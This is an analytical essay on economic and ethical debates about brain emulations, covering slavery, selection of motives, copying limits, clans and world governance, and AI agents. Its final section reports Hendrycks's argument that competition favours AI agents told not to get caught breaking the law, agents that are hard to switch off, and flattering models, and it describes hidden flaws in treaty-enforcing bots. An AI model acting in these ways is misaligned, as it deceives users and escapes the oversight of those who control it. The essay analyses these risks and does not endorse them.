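| Failures in credit markets may explain why owners did not convert slaves into debtors | The South had well-developed credit markets, which helped people buy slaves |

The correct population figures make it less reassuring that slaves were usually a minority. The point about credit matters more for uploads, because Hanson had listed better credit markets among the reasons slavery declined, but Southern lenders helped it grow. His preferred explanation for the South, that full control was especially productive on plantations, still holds, but it is a poor guide to how an owner would get the best work from a lawyer.

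Whether slavery makes an economy more productive is also a separate question from whether it is profitable for the owner, and Caplan's argument depends only on the second. In his 2016 talk *Does Enslaving Others Help the Economy or Not?*, the political economist Robert Wright called the belief that slavery was profitable for enslavers well supported.

Hanson's best argument is that owning an upload would bring in very little. He took it, in *Min Em Wage Enslaves?*, from a piece by the economist Paul Krugman about Russian serfdom. Krugman argued that landowners gain nothing by enslaving a man unless his wage as a free worker would be well above the cost of keeping him. Serfdom had died out in crowded Europe by 1300. It arose in Russia mainly in the 16th century, when newly opened land made workers scarce, which would otherwise have pushed up their wages.

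One of Ann's copies earns $15,000 a year and costs $10,000 to run, so someone who enslaved her could gain at most $5,000 a year. He would lose money if guarding her and her lower output together cost him more than a third of her wage. In reply to McCluskey, Hanson guessed that wages would typically be about 10 percent above subsistence. At that level she would earn $11,000, and a loss of just over 9 percent would make slavery unprofitable.

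The argument is much weaker at the beginning, when a copy can still earn $100,000, as a human lawyer does, and her owner could take $90,000 of it. If Caplan is right that the first arrangements would last, people would be making the rules when slavery was most profitable.

### Can threats make people think?

In Caplan's scenario, owners would rely on pain to motivate copied minds. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em* that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine physical labour, and that employers who want workers to be creative, think carefully or take the initiative mostly motivate them in other ways. He thought the best comparison for copied minds was with the few hundred most productive people alive, and asked who believed torture would make those people more productive in the long run.

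Caplan thought fear could make copied minds work productively, provided they couldn't quit. In his reply to Hanson, he pointed out that research on motivation mostly studies workers who are free to leave. His example was Stalin's nuclear scientists, who worked in fear of execution and produced a bomb quickly. He agreed that prisoners in Soviet and Nazi labour camps usually produced little, but thought this was because the camps existed to crush enemies.

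Caplan is right that ordinary workplaces can't show what pain would do to people who have to stay, because free workers leave employers who hurt them. But the Soviet bomb shows only that frightened people can do brilliant work, not that fear made their work better. American physicists had already built a bomb without such threats.

In an experiment on milder incentives, Erat and Gneezy (2016, *Incentives for creativity*) found that piece rates and competition both made people try harder, but piece rates did not make them more creative and competition made them less creative. This gives Hanson some support, though the experiment did not involve threats of pain. It also raises a problem for him, because his free uploads would compete for wages that barely cover the cost of their hardware.

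Caplan's argument also depends on owners knowing what their workers can do. In his example, a slaveholder who executes everyone below the 90th percentile of output has to kill nine workers in ten. An owner of copies could set a quota he knew each could meet. This might work for routine contracts, since the owner can have a dozen copies of Ann draft the same one and compare the results.

It would work less well for what the economist David Kreps calls knowledge jobs, where results are hard to measure and come from several people's efforts, and workers make many decisions with little supervision. The Society for Institutional & Organizational Economics describes a model in which close monitoring removes the reason to innovate. A worker who finds a faster method expects her firm to raise its target without raising her pay, so she doesn't look for one.

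The uploads' speed makes supervision even harder. McCluskey pointed out in a comment to Caplan that if a human owner checked on his uploads once a day, they would experience three or four years between checks. The owner could appoint uploads as overseers, but McCluskey expected them to sympathise with their staff, as human managers do. The overseers would also need to run a business for years without instructions, and it would be hard to make them both that independent and robot-like.

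### Docile or brilliant?

Caplan thought docile slaves would be more profitable because their owners would not have to spend anything on frightening them. He said this was why slaveholders sent rebellious slaves to "breakers". Hanson replied in *My Caplan Turing Test* that docility could matter so much only if rebellions were frequent and expensive. Owners would then have to bear the cost of rebellion or accept extremely docile workers who lacked initiative, and free workers would have the advantage either way.

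This assumes that very docile people are less capable. Hanson's evidence for that is mixed, because researchers treat docility as part of passivity, which is associated with both neuroticism and agreeableness. Today, neurotic people tend to be less productive and agreeable people more productive. Hanson had earlier allowed that docile minds might be the most productive.

If docility and productivity are unrelated, owners could select for both and give up only a modest amount of productivity. If they considered only the most docile 1 percent of seven billion people, they would have 70 million candidates. Assuming productivity follows a bell curve, the best thousand of these would be at least 4.2 standard deviations above average, compared with 5.1 for the best thousand of everyone. But when wages are close to running costs, a rival who didn't insist on docility could take the business with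 even a modest advantage in productivity.

Hanson and Caplan debated the resolution "Robots will eventually dominate the world and eliminate human abilities to earn wages" in New York on 17 October 2016 (Soho Forum, *2016 Events*). In her column *What Will Happen When the Robots Take Over?*, Lenore Skenazy (2016) reported that Hanson expected chief executives to want the most brilliant workers, even if that meant copying cut-throats. Caplan asked why anyone would copy people who might kill them, when humans had bred lovable dogs from fierce wolves. He also doubted that many people would agree to die so that a computer could simulate them. Hanson thought they might once they saw others doing it.

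Hanson and Caplan also argued about the word "dominate". Caplan (2016) wrote that he was surprised when Hanson said tractors already dominate agriculture. He also reported that Hanson gave a 30 percent chance of uploads exterminating humanity within a year, and Hanson commented that he had meant at most 30 percent. The debate was a draw, with equal numbers of audience members switching to each side.

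Dogs show that people who control an animal's reproduction can make it obedient and keep it useful. But breeders had many generations to accumulate new traits, while the owners of the first uploads could choose only among temperaments that living people already had. Dogs also haven't had to do work as complex as managing a law firm. And the comparison assumes that humans would control the copying, which Hanson disputed.

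### Would anyone leave the minds alone?

Scott Alexander, in *Book Review* (May 2016), accepted most of Hanson's picture of an upload society but did not expect the uploads to stay human for long. He agreed that uploads chosen for their love of work could be happy working 18 hours a day. He found it hard to object on utilitarian grounds, though he still wanted to defend his own values.

Alexander thought uploading would remove the main obstacles to brain research. Scientists can't easily open a living brain without harming the patient, and governments object to such experiments. With uploads, scientists could run a controlled trial on thousands of copies of the same person and restore any harmed copy from a backup.

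Hanson had said it was possible that tweaks to copied minds would greatly reduce sexual desire. Alexander replied that a high dose of the antidepressant Paxil can already do this, and predicted that employers would make the change "about ten minutes after the advent of the Age of Em".

Stimulants would come next, since uploads have no bodies for the drugs to damage and engineers could apply the effect only to the parts of the brain where it helped. Alexander feared that workers would become unable to let their minds wander. Worse, an employer might control an upload's reward centre, the part of the brain that makes things feel good, and leave her wanting only to finish her task, a condition he thought more abject than slavery.

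Alexander thought this process would end in an "Ascended Economy", an idea he took from his reading of the philosopher Nick Land. Companies replace their workers and managers with algorithms, then do without human shareholders and customers too. A battery factory supplies the trucks that carry materials to other factories, and nobody is left to benefit. This resembles Bostrom's mindless outsourcers, although some of Alexander's workers might still look vaguely human.

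In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underestimated how useful human traits are. These traits helped our ancestors compete, he argued, so engineers would usually do better to repair and reuse them than to discard them. Breaks raise output even among motivated workers. He added that a worker whose mind wanders may notice a hidden problem, and that people who pay attention to their colleagues often get further than those who focus only on the task. Love and sex can help people form useful relationships.

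Hanson added that Alexander, who wrote long essays on top of a demanding full-time job, was just the sort of person an upload economy would copy "pretty much just as he is". But Hanson said he could offer no long-term assurances.

His reply is convincing for the first copies but less so for later ones, because even a small improvement would be worth a lot. According to figures Alexander quotes from the book, people lose about 0.1 percent of their mental performance for each minute they work and recover 1 percent for each minute they rest, so breaks take up roughly a tenth of the working day. A tweak that removed the need for breaks would get about a tenth more work from the same hardware, a gain as large as the whole gap Hanson guesses between wages and subsistence.

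A commenter on Hanson's reply pointed out that whoever discovered such a tweak could license it across an entire industry. Many people would therefore look for one, and at upload speeds the search might not take long.

A mind might not divide neatly into parts that can be kept or removed. When a reader of Caplan's review suggested keeping the intellect and removing self-awareness, Hanson replied that nobody knows of a part of the brain that could be cut out to do this while the rest keeps working. Another reader told Hanson that Alexander's fear made most sense if intelligence is a single simple algorithm and everything else in the mind is clutter.

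Alexander's examples require much less than that. Doctors already prescribe drugs that change desire and attention without knowing how the brain produces thought. So uploads might lose their interest in sex or their tendency to daydream quite early, but keep traits closely tied to their ability to reason for much longer.

### Who does the selecting?

Hanson, Caplan and Alexander all expected competition to shape these minds. They disagreed about the result largely because they assumed different people would do the choosing.

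| Who chooses | What they want | Who gets copied |
|---|---|---|
| The upload | A life she thinks worth living | People who like the work, or who value even a hard life |
| A lender | A large share of her earnings | Able people who keep little for themselves |
| An owner | Profit, obedience and his own safety | Able people who will not resist |
| A buyer of her work | Good work at a low price | The most productive people, whatever they are like |

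In 1994 Hanson relied mainly on uploads and lenders to choose which minds were copied, but by 2016 he was relying on buyers. Caplan thought of owners as making the choice. Alexander worried about employers who could alter the workers they already had, and so would choose among alterations more than among people.

Buyers may want obedience as well. Caplan argued in a later post on artificial intelligence, *AGI Will Be Just Like Subservience Except*, that machines will obey their owners because virtually all customers want them to. One reader replied that customers also want ability and will trade one for the other, as a chief executive does when she hires a capable but opinionated manager. Buyers of uploads' work would face the same choice. They might insist on obedience from a bodyguard but tolerate a good deal of argument from an inventor.

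Hanson expected competition to settle such questions in favour of the most productive arrangement. Caplan gave more weight to sympathy. He thought, for instance, that Americans would not enslave Canada even if it were profitable, and that few would consider it. If sympathy is what protects workers now, uploads who receive none are in danger no matter how productive free labour is.

Real owners have not always put output first. After reading a collection of advice that American slaveholders wrote for one another, Hanson concluded that dominant groups claim their rules are meant to help but use them more to display dominance. An owner like that might choose docile uploads even though they earned him less. Competitors could drive him out of business by hiring free uploads who worked better, but only where the law allowed uploads to work for themselves.

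## Could law, clans or a world authority stop the selection?

A country that disliked the results of this competition could start by taxing copies. In 1994 Hanson thought that politicians who had to do something about uploads should tax them instead of forbidding them, and give the money to people who would otherwise lose out. He expected such a tax to slow the growth of total wealth, but thought wealth would still grow faster than in a world with no uploads.

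### What a tax would change

In the earlier lawyer example, each copy costs $10,000 a year to run. Ann asks for another $5,000 and Beth for another $40,000, so copies of Ann take over the trade at a wage of $15,000. Suppose a government now charges $20,000 a year for every working copy, raising the wage to $35,000. If clients want 3,500 lawyers at that price, the tax raises $70 million a year. That would pay $70,000 to each of the 1,000 human lawyers who used to earn $100,000, without requiring them to work.

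Copies of Ann would still do all the drafting. Beth's copies would now need a wage of $70,000, so Ann's would undercut them by as much as before. A flat tax limits the number of copies and compensates the losers, but it doesn't affect whose motives spread. It even helps the most productive minds, because a lawyer who works three times as fast as Ann pays the tax once, while three copies of Ann doing the same work would pay it three times.

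A tax that rose with the size of the clan would interfere more with the selection. If every copy paid $20 a year for each member of her clan, Ann's copies would need a wage of $50,000 once there were 1,750 of them, and at that wage Beth's copies would be worth making. But other people with Ann's tastes would enter the trade long before Beth, since copies in small clans would pay almost no tax. The trade would end up with many clans instead of one, most of which would want much the same things.

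Hanson thought especially heavy taxes on uploads might be unwise for another reason. He wrote that short people could in principle rise up tonight and kill tall people, but don't, partly because some of their best friends are tall. Violence is more common between groups that live apart, so he wanted uploads to work, lend and trade through the same institutions as everyone else.

Hanson argued against bans mostly because computers would keep getting cheaper while the bans lasted. If their price halves every two years, as in his 2001 growth model, a ten-year ban would make uploads 32 times cheaper by the time they arrived. An upload that would have cost $320,000 a year to run and competed with only a few specialists would instead cost $10,000 and compete with most professionals at once. The first people scanned would also have a bigger head start, and Hanson thought sudden changes were more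 likely to cause wars and unrest.

This is a good argument against a ban that holds back uploading while everything it needs keeps improving. It is weaker against a gradual limit, such as a law that let 1,000 uploads start work in the first year and 2,000 in the next. Delay would also give people time to follow Hanson's advice to diversify their assets before wages fell. In a footnote, he acknowledged that delay would probably make the arrival of atom-by-atom manufacturing less sudden, because ordinary factories would have caught up by then. The effect of delay therefore depends on what else improves in the meantime.

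### Hours, permits and hidden copies

In their 2006 exchange, Hughes wanted to go well beyond taxes. If competition favoured diligent drones, he argued, society should create pressures that favoured other traits. He proposed a 50-hour limit on the working week, a ban on drugs or chips that make workers loyal, and a rule that every upload must keep at least 30 percent of its computing time for unpaid "personal" enrichment. He also wanted limits on how many copies uploads could make.

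The 50-hour week wouldn't protect a spur who exists for only two hours, because she would never come near the limit. The 30 percent rule is better designed because it applies to spurs too. A spur with two hours of work to do would get another 51 minutes for herself. Her employer would have to pay for 43 percent more computing time, a substantial cost but one it could survive if every competitor had to pay it too.

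Hanson argued that upload wages could be high only if the total number of uploads were limited. To avoid selection as well, a government would have to severely limit how many copies each person could have. He called these "hard facts" and said he wasn't advocating anything.

Limiting the total number of uploads would have a different effect from limiting the copies of each person. Suppose a government issues a million permits for uploads. Wages rise because labour is scarce, but if anyone can buy a permit, the highest bidders will be lenders backing whichever minds earn most and keep least for themselves, so the selection continues. A limit of 100 copies per person would keep at least 10,000 different people in the population, whoever bid for the permits, but all of them could still be workaholics.

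Shulman and Bostrom (2020) later considered how to ration copies in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*. They thought that if people could produce a baby every few minutes by pouring garden debris into a reactor, societies would soon restrict reproduction. Parents might have to post a bond large enough to meet the child's needs, or get a permit under a quota. They saw no unfairness in applying the same rules to digital minds. Someone who copied herself might also have to share her single vote with her copies.

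A basic income, which Hughes supported, would fail without some limit on copying. A fund of $1 billion a year gives 100,000 uploads $10,000 each. If their number doubles every month, after ten months each gets less than $10 a year. A bond at least ensures that new copies can pay for their upkeep. But most uploads would have to borrow the money for it, so lenders would still choose who gets copied.

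Each of these rules gives people a reason to cheat. In Hanson's example, John Smith is an upload who wants to start a business with 10,000 employees. Hardware for an upload costs $1 a year, but regulation has raised the legal wage to $100 a year. Hiring 10,000 workers legally would cost him $1,000,000 a year. Secretly making 10,000 copies of himself would cost $10,000 a year plus whatever he spends on hiding the computers, and his copies presumably wouldn't complain. To catch him, inspectors would have to look inside every computer that could run an upload reasonably efficiently, or know how many people it takes to make any product.

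Hughes was not persuaded. Employers already evade minimum wage laws, he wrote, and nobody concludes that states should give up on labour law. He broke the speed limit every day on his way to work and had received two tickets in ten years, because catching everyone would take too many police officers. Cheap automatic detection would change that, and the public could then decide how strictly to enforce the limit.

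Hanson found it hard to imagine regulation raising upload wages to more than ten times their unregulated level. He gave no calculation, but the John Smith example suggests one. Smith will hide copies as long as the legal wage exceeds the cost of hardware plus the cost of hiding, including the risk of punishment. Nobody knows what hiding would cost, but the ceiling would be ten times the unregulated wage if hiding an upload costs about nine times as much as running one, and twice that wage if hiding only doubles the cost of an upload.

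A large data centre could easily hide the power used by John Smith's 10,000 copies. By the estimates in Hanson's 1994 article, an upload running at 260 times human speed would use about 16 watts, so all the copies together would draw 160 kilowatts, roughly as much as 130 American homes. His output would be harder to hide, since clients and tax inspectors might wonder how one man was doing the work of 10,000. Hanson also mentioned in 1994 that the law could hold all copies of a person responsible for what any one of them did, which would give every honest John Smith in other jobs a reason to report the dishonest one.

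Hughes could still be right even if Hanson's ceiling is correct. An upload who earns ten times her upkeep can spend nine tenths of her income on something else. Hanson's conclusion that upload wages would be very low by today's standards follows from his assumption that hardware costs $1 a year. With Ann's $15,000 instead, ten times upkeep would be $150,000, which is more than the human lawyers ever made.

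Inspection might also become less intrusive than it sounds. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) says that society must be able to see inside privately owned computers, because otherwise someone could imprison or torture minds there undetected. The inspector could be a digital mind that searches everything, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories. Bostrom and Shulman concede that cryptography might make some things easier to hide.

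These measures would not work if John Smith could move his computers abroad. Hanson wrote that a government would have to prevent "free wage zones", which would require global governance, and Hughes replied, "Here we agree." Interviewed for io9's *What will life be like when digital brains outnumber humans?*, Hanson said that high minimum wages would put a jurisdiction at a disadvantage. He thought the regulations most likely to spread were those that would make a place more competitive, such as better auctions for city land.

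### When a clan limits its own numbers

A clan might limit its copying without any law, because it could earn more by keeping its members scarce. Suppose Ann's clan has no close rival, and clients would hire 2,300 of its lawyers at $49,000 each. The clan would then earn about $90 million a year above its running costs, compared with $50 million if it supplied 10,000 lawyers at $15,000, and it would have fewer members, each much richer.

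Any copy could still gain by secretly making a few more copies, which is Finney's trap again. To avoid it, the clan would have to centralise decisions about copying, as Hanson suggested, or restrain its members through informal pressure.

The arrangement breaks down when Dora, a lawyer with Ann's abilities and tastes, uploads too. At Ann's price each copy of Dora would net $39,000, so her clan has a strong reason to offer $48,000 and take the clients. Ann's clan has to match that offer, and the price falls toward $15,000. Two clans might keep the price up, since each would see at once if the other cut its price. Twenty clans would find this much harder, because each would get $4.5 million of the $90 million but could briefly take nearly all of it by undercutting the rest.

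Clans are safer from this selection in small trades. Hanson told io9 that the wage for a job must cover an upload's hardware, her share of the training cost, and whatever extra it takes to get two productive uploads to compete for the work. If training costs $10 million and two clans split a trade with 10,000 jobs, each clan can recover the money by earning $2,000 per copy above running costs. In a trade with 100 jobs, each would need $200,000 per copy. A second clan may well decide not to enter, and the first can then live comfortably for as long as its speciality lasts.

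So competition would leave some clans room for comfort, but a clan could instead spend its profits on training its members to enter someone else's trade.

### Copies that would die for the clan

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that clans might become far more united than any human family. He used "superorganism" for a group of related uploads whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims. The abstract of his January 2010 Oxford seminar, *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*, compares such groups to social insects.

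Shulman thought this readiness would be extremely profitable. A clan could give every short task to a spur copied from a worker at her most alert. He guessed that this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than about an hour. A clan could also teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, keep the best performer as the template for the next generation, and delete the rest. Workers who cared mainly about their own survival would object to both practices. Replacing workers often would also keep their loyalties stable.

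Such a clan could also limit how many copies it makes. Shulman pointed out that anyone who spent a fortune improving an upload would lose most of the benefit if the improved copies multiplied freely and drove down their own wages. Patents might help, but the temptation to pirate a mind would be enormous. A superorganism with stable shared values could avoid excess copying and spend the profits on more experiments.

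He did not think this would require very strange people. In a survey of philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere, more than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought the person dies. Others might accept deletion the way a soldier accepts death for her country, knowing that other copies will carry on their life's work.

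Even a fairly selfish upload has a reason to make her copies loyal to one another. If Ann is about to split into two and cares equally about both successors, she will want each to care about the other as much as about herself, because otherwise one may enrich herself at the other's expense. So she might agree to training that makes her successors less selfish than she is.

Superorganisms would solve Finney's problem, because nobody in a clan would make a copy that the clan did not want. But clans would still compete with one another, and when wages barely cover hardware, a modest advantage lets one clan outbid the others for computers. Selection would then act on whole clans, favoring those whose members gave up the most. A clan that voted itself shorter hours, as a country can, would lose ground to clans that didn't.

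Hanson was not convinced. In his blog post *Shulman On Superorgs*, he observed that successful species and organisations often enforce loyalty on a small scale but much less on a large one. People share aims more closely in a team or a firm than in a nation. As parts of a large system adapt to different circumstances, their values drift apart. A clan could prevent that by restarting everyone from a single template, but it would lose what its members had learned in their separate jobs, and the copy who was best on average might be worse at each job than a specialist.

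He also thought that property, contracts and trade would bring most of the same gains more cheaply. Farmers have never belonged to a superorganism, yet they have always faced starvation if they could not grow enough food. Before an upload is copied, she can agree that the copy will start with certain resources and end when it can no longer pay for itself. A society needs property rights anyway to stop one clan from stealing another's members, and extending them to dealings within a clan would cost little.

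Hanson is probably right that contracts would be enough for short tasks. They are less useful for commitments that no court will enforce, such as an agreement to keep prices high or a promise not to sell one's own skills to pirates. Hanson accepted that workers copied from the same highly trained upload would find it easier to cooperate, but he disputed that this cooperation would keep scaling up until a few clans ran the world.

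United clans would be hard for any government to control. Bostrom and Shulman noted that the law relies on the threat of punishment, which doesn't deter a copy who expects to be deleted that night. The state would have to threaten the clan's goals or punish whoever made the copy. A clan with members in many countries could survive anything a single country did to it.

### Changing what competition rewards

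Bostrom wanted to protect eudaemonic agents, the conscious minds that still make time for play. In his 2004 essay, he argued that society could do this in only two ways. It could prevent other kinds of mind from arising, or it could change what it takes to succeed so that eudaemonic minds did best.

Bostrom thought that trying to prevent dangerous motives from arising would fail even if every copy were perfect. People grow up, pick up ideas and acquire new abilities, and an upload who combines parts from several minds may turn into something nobody predicted. Some people alive today already have the motives he feared. A society that tried to rule out every dangerous change would have to forbid experiment and reform, and he found such a "fossilized" world undesirable in itself. He accepted narrower laws, such as a ban on building powerful machines with goals hostile to human values.

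Bostrom found changing the rewards more promising. He did not regard this as propping up the unfit, because laws and customs already affect who flourishes. Like Hanson, he preferred a tax to a ban. A government could tax uploads who outsource parts of their minds and subsidise those who stay whole, so that uploads would still outsource the tasks where it saved most. The government would not have to favour eudaemonic minds everywhere. These minds could live alongside useful machines with no inner life, much as people benefit from other species, as long as the machines did not take over the niches where eudaemonic minds make their living.

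Unlike a flat tax on copies, a subsidy for minds that keep up friendship and play would change which minds spread. But someone would have to decide which minds qualify, and a clan that wanted the subsidy could learn to fake friendship and play convincingly. That may not matter much for early uploads, since they are whole human minds whatever they do for money.

### Does it take a single world power?

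Bostrom concluded that only a "singleton" could sustain a policy of subsidising play. His *What is a Singleton?* (2005) defines this as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the major features of its domain. Without one, a country that subsidised play would grow more slowly than one that didn't, unless the policy happened to make it more productive, and selection would start again between countries. Governments that saw this coming might drop their subsidies before any rival overtook them.

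The speed of an upload economy makes this a serious worry. If nine of ten equal powers adopted protective rules that slowed their growth, so that their economies doubled every five weeks instead of every four, the tenth would have 40 percent of the world's wealth after one year and 80 percent after two. At present growth rates, the shift would be much slower. If nine countries grew by 4 percent a year and the tenth by 5 percent, the tenth would need almost 190 years to reach 40 percent. Governments today can therefore keep policies that slow growth slightly, but an upload state with similar policies might lose its place in the world within months.

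But the nine powers, like the clan that spent money on concerts, are still getting richer. After two years each has nearly two million times its original wealth, and they could go on subsidising play indefinitely if the tenth power left them alone. To conclude from the cost of local control that only a singleton could stop the selection, Bostrom must also assume that the fastest-growing power would take what the others have or everything still unclaimed.

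Bostrom and Shulman thought that a race to grow until one side could dominate the other was more likely than an immediate attack, and that coercion would become easy and tempting once someone had won. Shulman's 2010 paper describes a grimmer case, in which two powers have weapons such that whoever strikes first destroys the other but loses 90 percent of its own population in the retaliation. Ordinary people would regard that loss as a catastrophe, but a superorganism, which deletes and replaces its members every day, might accept it.

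The outcome then depends on how many resources defence requires, and Hanson wrote in 1994 that uploads had no clear implications for the balance between attack and defence. If defence requires few resources, a slow-growing country can keep its territory and its people's leisure time, though it probably won't gain territory elsewhere in the solar system.

Bostrom's conclusion is also less drastic than it sounds, because he counted so many things as singletons. They include a democratic world government, a world dictatorship, an overwhelmingly powerful machine, a stable alliance of leading powers, and a widely shared moral code that ensured its own enforcement. This makes it nearly true by definition that only a singleton can stop selection everywhere. He has not shown that stopping it requires a world government. A treaty that limited copying and left its members to run everything else might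 be enough, if they could trust one another to keep it.

Shulman described how two rival states, each run by copies from a different clan, might inspect each other. They would form inspection teams with members from both clans and run each team inside a program whose code everyone can read. Both sides would see whatever the inspectors see. Any member could raise the alarm without the others' consent, but messages would have to be short and public so that nobody could hide secrets in them. The states would regularly return the inspectors to an earlier saved version to keep them from taking home what they had learned. If more clans joined, Shulman thought, the system could grow into a singleton.

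Bostrom and Shulman later called enforcers of this kind "treaty bots" and noted that one side might build in a hidden flaw that the other was not clever enough to find. The less skilled side could instead build the enforcer and let the more skilled side inspect it, but that works only if the less skilled side can build a good enough one.

### A power that nobody can remove

The same methods would make a tyranny very hard to overthrow. Shulman wrote that a ruler could fill an army, a civil service and a police force with copies of a single loyal mind, and assign a copy to watch each of the other residents. Fresh copies would replace them before any had time to reconsider their loyalty. He thought such a force could uphold a liberal constitution or "an appalling and permanent totalitarianism" equally well. Dictators today need generals and officials who might turn against them. Bostrom and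 Shulman warned that a despot with better tools of control would have less need to please anyone.

Bostrom wrote in the abstract of his paper on singletons that one could be good, bad or neutral. He ended the 2004 essay by acknowledging that creating one might raise the risk of a permanent, global oppressive regime. He treated what people should promote now as a separate question.

Hughes admired the essay but doubted that it would win much support. He thought most people would not want to live under a despot or a superintelligent machine, and would not trust a moral code to deter defectors. During the 2006 debate he had considered a proposal for a friendly artificial intelligence to keep uploads and biological humans in separate regions. He wrote that if people could not hold the AI to account, its rule would be a benevolent monarchy, and their only option would be to "cross your fingers".

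Bostrom's argument works much better as a warning that one country's protective laws may not last than as a reason to create a world authority in advance. He claimed only that competition might ruin the future, and a bad world authority could ruin it just as permanently. A treaty between several clans, each able to warn the others, looks safer than a single ruler, though it would be slower to act and easier to break.

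A world authority would also have to choose its officials, and if it copied them from a few templates, its choice of templates would determine the motives of billions of minds. Shulman suggested that people might do best to shape the character of the first uploads by carefully selecting, testing and cultivating them, so that any clans or world order that grew out of them would stay closer to human values. Whoever paid for the first scans would then have more influence over the outcome than any later legislature.

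## Does the argument depend on uploads arriving before AI?

Shulman's advice to choose the first uploads carefully depends on human minds being worth copying when uploading becomes possible. Hanson made this a condition of his argument in 1994 by assuming that uploads would come before human-level AI. In *The Age of Em*, he expected other kinds of AI to be less than halfway to human ability when uploads arrived. In 2026 the order looks reversed. AI agents already write software and do other skilled work, and a company can run as many copies of one as its computers allow, while brain emulation has not got far beyond worms and flies.

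Hanson's forecast about wages depends only on workers being cheap to copy, so most of it also applies to AI. His forecast about motives is harder to apply to AI because it starts from a population of human minds.

### How far brain emulation has got

In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimated that fewer than 500 people in the world were working directly on brain emulation as of that September. By then, researchers had complete wiring diagrams for the worm *C. elegans* and the adult fruit fly, and models of the whole fly brain had successfully predicted how its circuits behave during feeding and grooming. The largest piece of mouse brain reconstructed in detail was a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, about 0.2 percent of the brain, with some 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses. The largest human piece was about the same size, less than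 a millionth of a human brain, and people had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 cells in it.

The cost of mapping neural wiring has fallen from an estimated $16,500 per neuron for the first worm diagram to roughly $100 per neuron in recent work on zebrafish larvae. Even at that price, mapping the 86 billion or so neurons in a human brain would cost about $8.6 trillion, and the images would fill more than two billion terabytes.

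Running a mind also takes more than a wiring diagram. Hanson's procedure needs a rule for how each kind of brain part behaves, and nobody can yet reliably infer a neuron's behavior from its structure. Nor has anyone recorded more than 90 percent of an animal's neurons individually and at the same time, so there is little data to check a model against. Zanichelli and colleagues also require a minimal emulation to form and lose connections as a brain does. Without some ability of this kind to learn, an upload of Ann, the contract lawyer, might forget each client as soon as she finished working with him.

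Computing power is a smaller obstacle. By one estimate, simulating a mouse brain takes about a hundred trillion calculations a second. A single advanced graphics chip is fast enough for that, but it doesn't have enough memory. Hanson was therefore right that hardware might be ready long before anyone understood the brain.

But Hanson expected people to use that hardware either by copying a brain or by working out how to program a mind. Developers instead trained large networks on examples until the networks became capable. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, observed that his colleagues used to talk about "designing" AIs and now talk about "steering" them. Training had one of the advantages Hanson had seen in uploading, because developers could produce a capable mind without understanding how it worked.

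### Hanson's plan to study the alternative

Hanson considered the possibility that AI would come before uploads. In May 2015, with *The Age of Em* still in draft, he wrote a George Mason University research proposal, *AI As Software Broad Analysis*. It lists three ways human-level AI might arrive: through brain emulation, the steady accumulation of software tools, or a breakthrough in the design of minds. He proposed to spend three years studying the accumulation of software, assuming that its costs would follow familiar patterns and that no single developer would dominate. A budget prepared for the funder Open Philanthropy put the cost at $264,525.

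Hanson expected this kind of AI to bring a smoother transition than uploads would. An incomplete emulation is worth little, so uploads might go from useless to highly profitable quite suddenly, whereas software that falls short of human ability can still earn money. He was right about the software, since businesses were paying for AI long before it could do a whole job. His picture of accumulating tools matches recent progress less well, because much of that progress has come from training a few large, general models.

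### Wages when any worker can be copied

Hanson's 2001 growth model treated uploads and artificial programs as the same kind of labour. More recent economists mostly leave brains out of their models. Restrepo's model, for example, ties wages to the cost of replacing a worker with computing power. Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in *Discussion*, praised him for defining artificial general intelligence in economic terms. His definition covers both uploads and trained models because it concerns what machines can do, not how they think.

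Restrepo distinguishes "bottleneck" work, which is essential for growth, from "supplementary" work, which is not. As computing power expands, the economy automates all of the bottleneck work but may leave some supplementary work to people. He suggests that much of today's work may never be automated, because the computing power would be more useful elsewhere (Fortune, 2026). For example, if replacing a waiter takes computing power that could earn $40,000 a year in medical research, a restaurant will keep a human waiter who accepts $35,000.

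Like the other reasons for optimism about human wages, this one doesn't help an uploaded waiter, because he would have to outbid the research laboratory for the hardware he runs on.

Wages need not fall steadily either. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified model in which wages rise at first as machines take over some tasks, then collapse before the machines can do everything. If that is right, we could see good wages during the early years of AI whether or not Hanson was right, so wages alone may not settle the matter until late in the process.

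Kulveit and colleagues cite *The Age of Em* when they argue that investors will prefer AI labour because companies can copy it cheaply. Hanson's argument begins with the same step, but applies it to workers made by scanning human brains.

### Motives that come from training

An investor who wants an upload with different motives has to find a different person to scan. An AI developer can retrain a model if customers dislike one of its dispositions, because these come from the material the model learns from and the behaviour its trainers reward. Some of the traits Hanson discussed, such as the wish for children, have no obvious place in a machine that never had a childhood, though a model may write movingly about them.

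Zanichelli and colleagues use a similar case to explain the difference between simulating a person and emulating her. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate her style and opinions. If asked about a childhood event missing from the diary, it would probably make up a memory, while a true emulation would remember the event or admit that it couldn't. The imitation is not an upload, and its human-sounding opinions are weak evidence of human motives, but it might still draft contracts well enough to take Ann's clients.

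Developers and buyers nevertheless decide which models run in large numbers, and so which dispositions spread, but they may not choose the dispositions they want. Hendrycks pointed out that when people reward answers they believe to be true, they also reward a model for telling them what they expect to hear. A flattering model could then outsell an honest one even if every customer said they preferred honesty.

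### Hendrycks's argument from natural selection

Hendrycks thinks competition will turn such choices into a form of natural selection that produces selfish AI. He borrows three conditions for natural selection from the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals differ, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some kinds propagate faster than others. AI models meet all three, because they differ in their goals and abilities, developers build new ones from old ones, and companies copy the successful ones.

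In one of his examples, companies give their agents open-ended goals with limits attached. Most agents have the rule "don't break the law", but a less scrupulous company changes this to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent has more options and so sometimes earns more. Rivals either keep the stricter rule and lose business or copy the looser one. Similarly, agents that are hard to switch off will tend to outlast others, whatever anyone intended.

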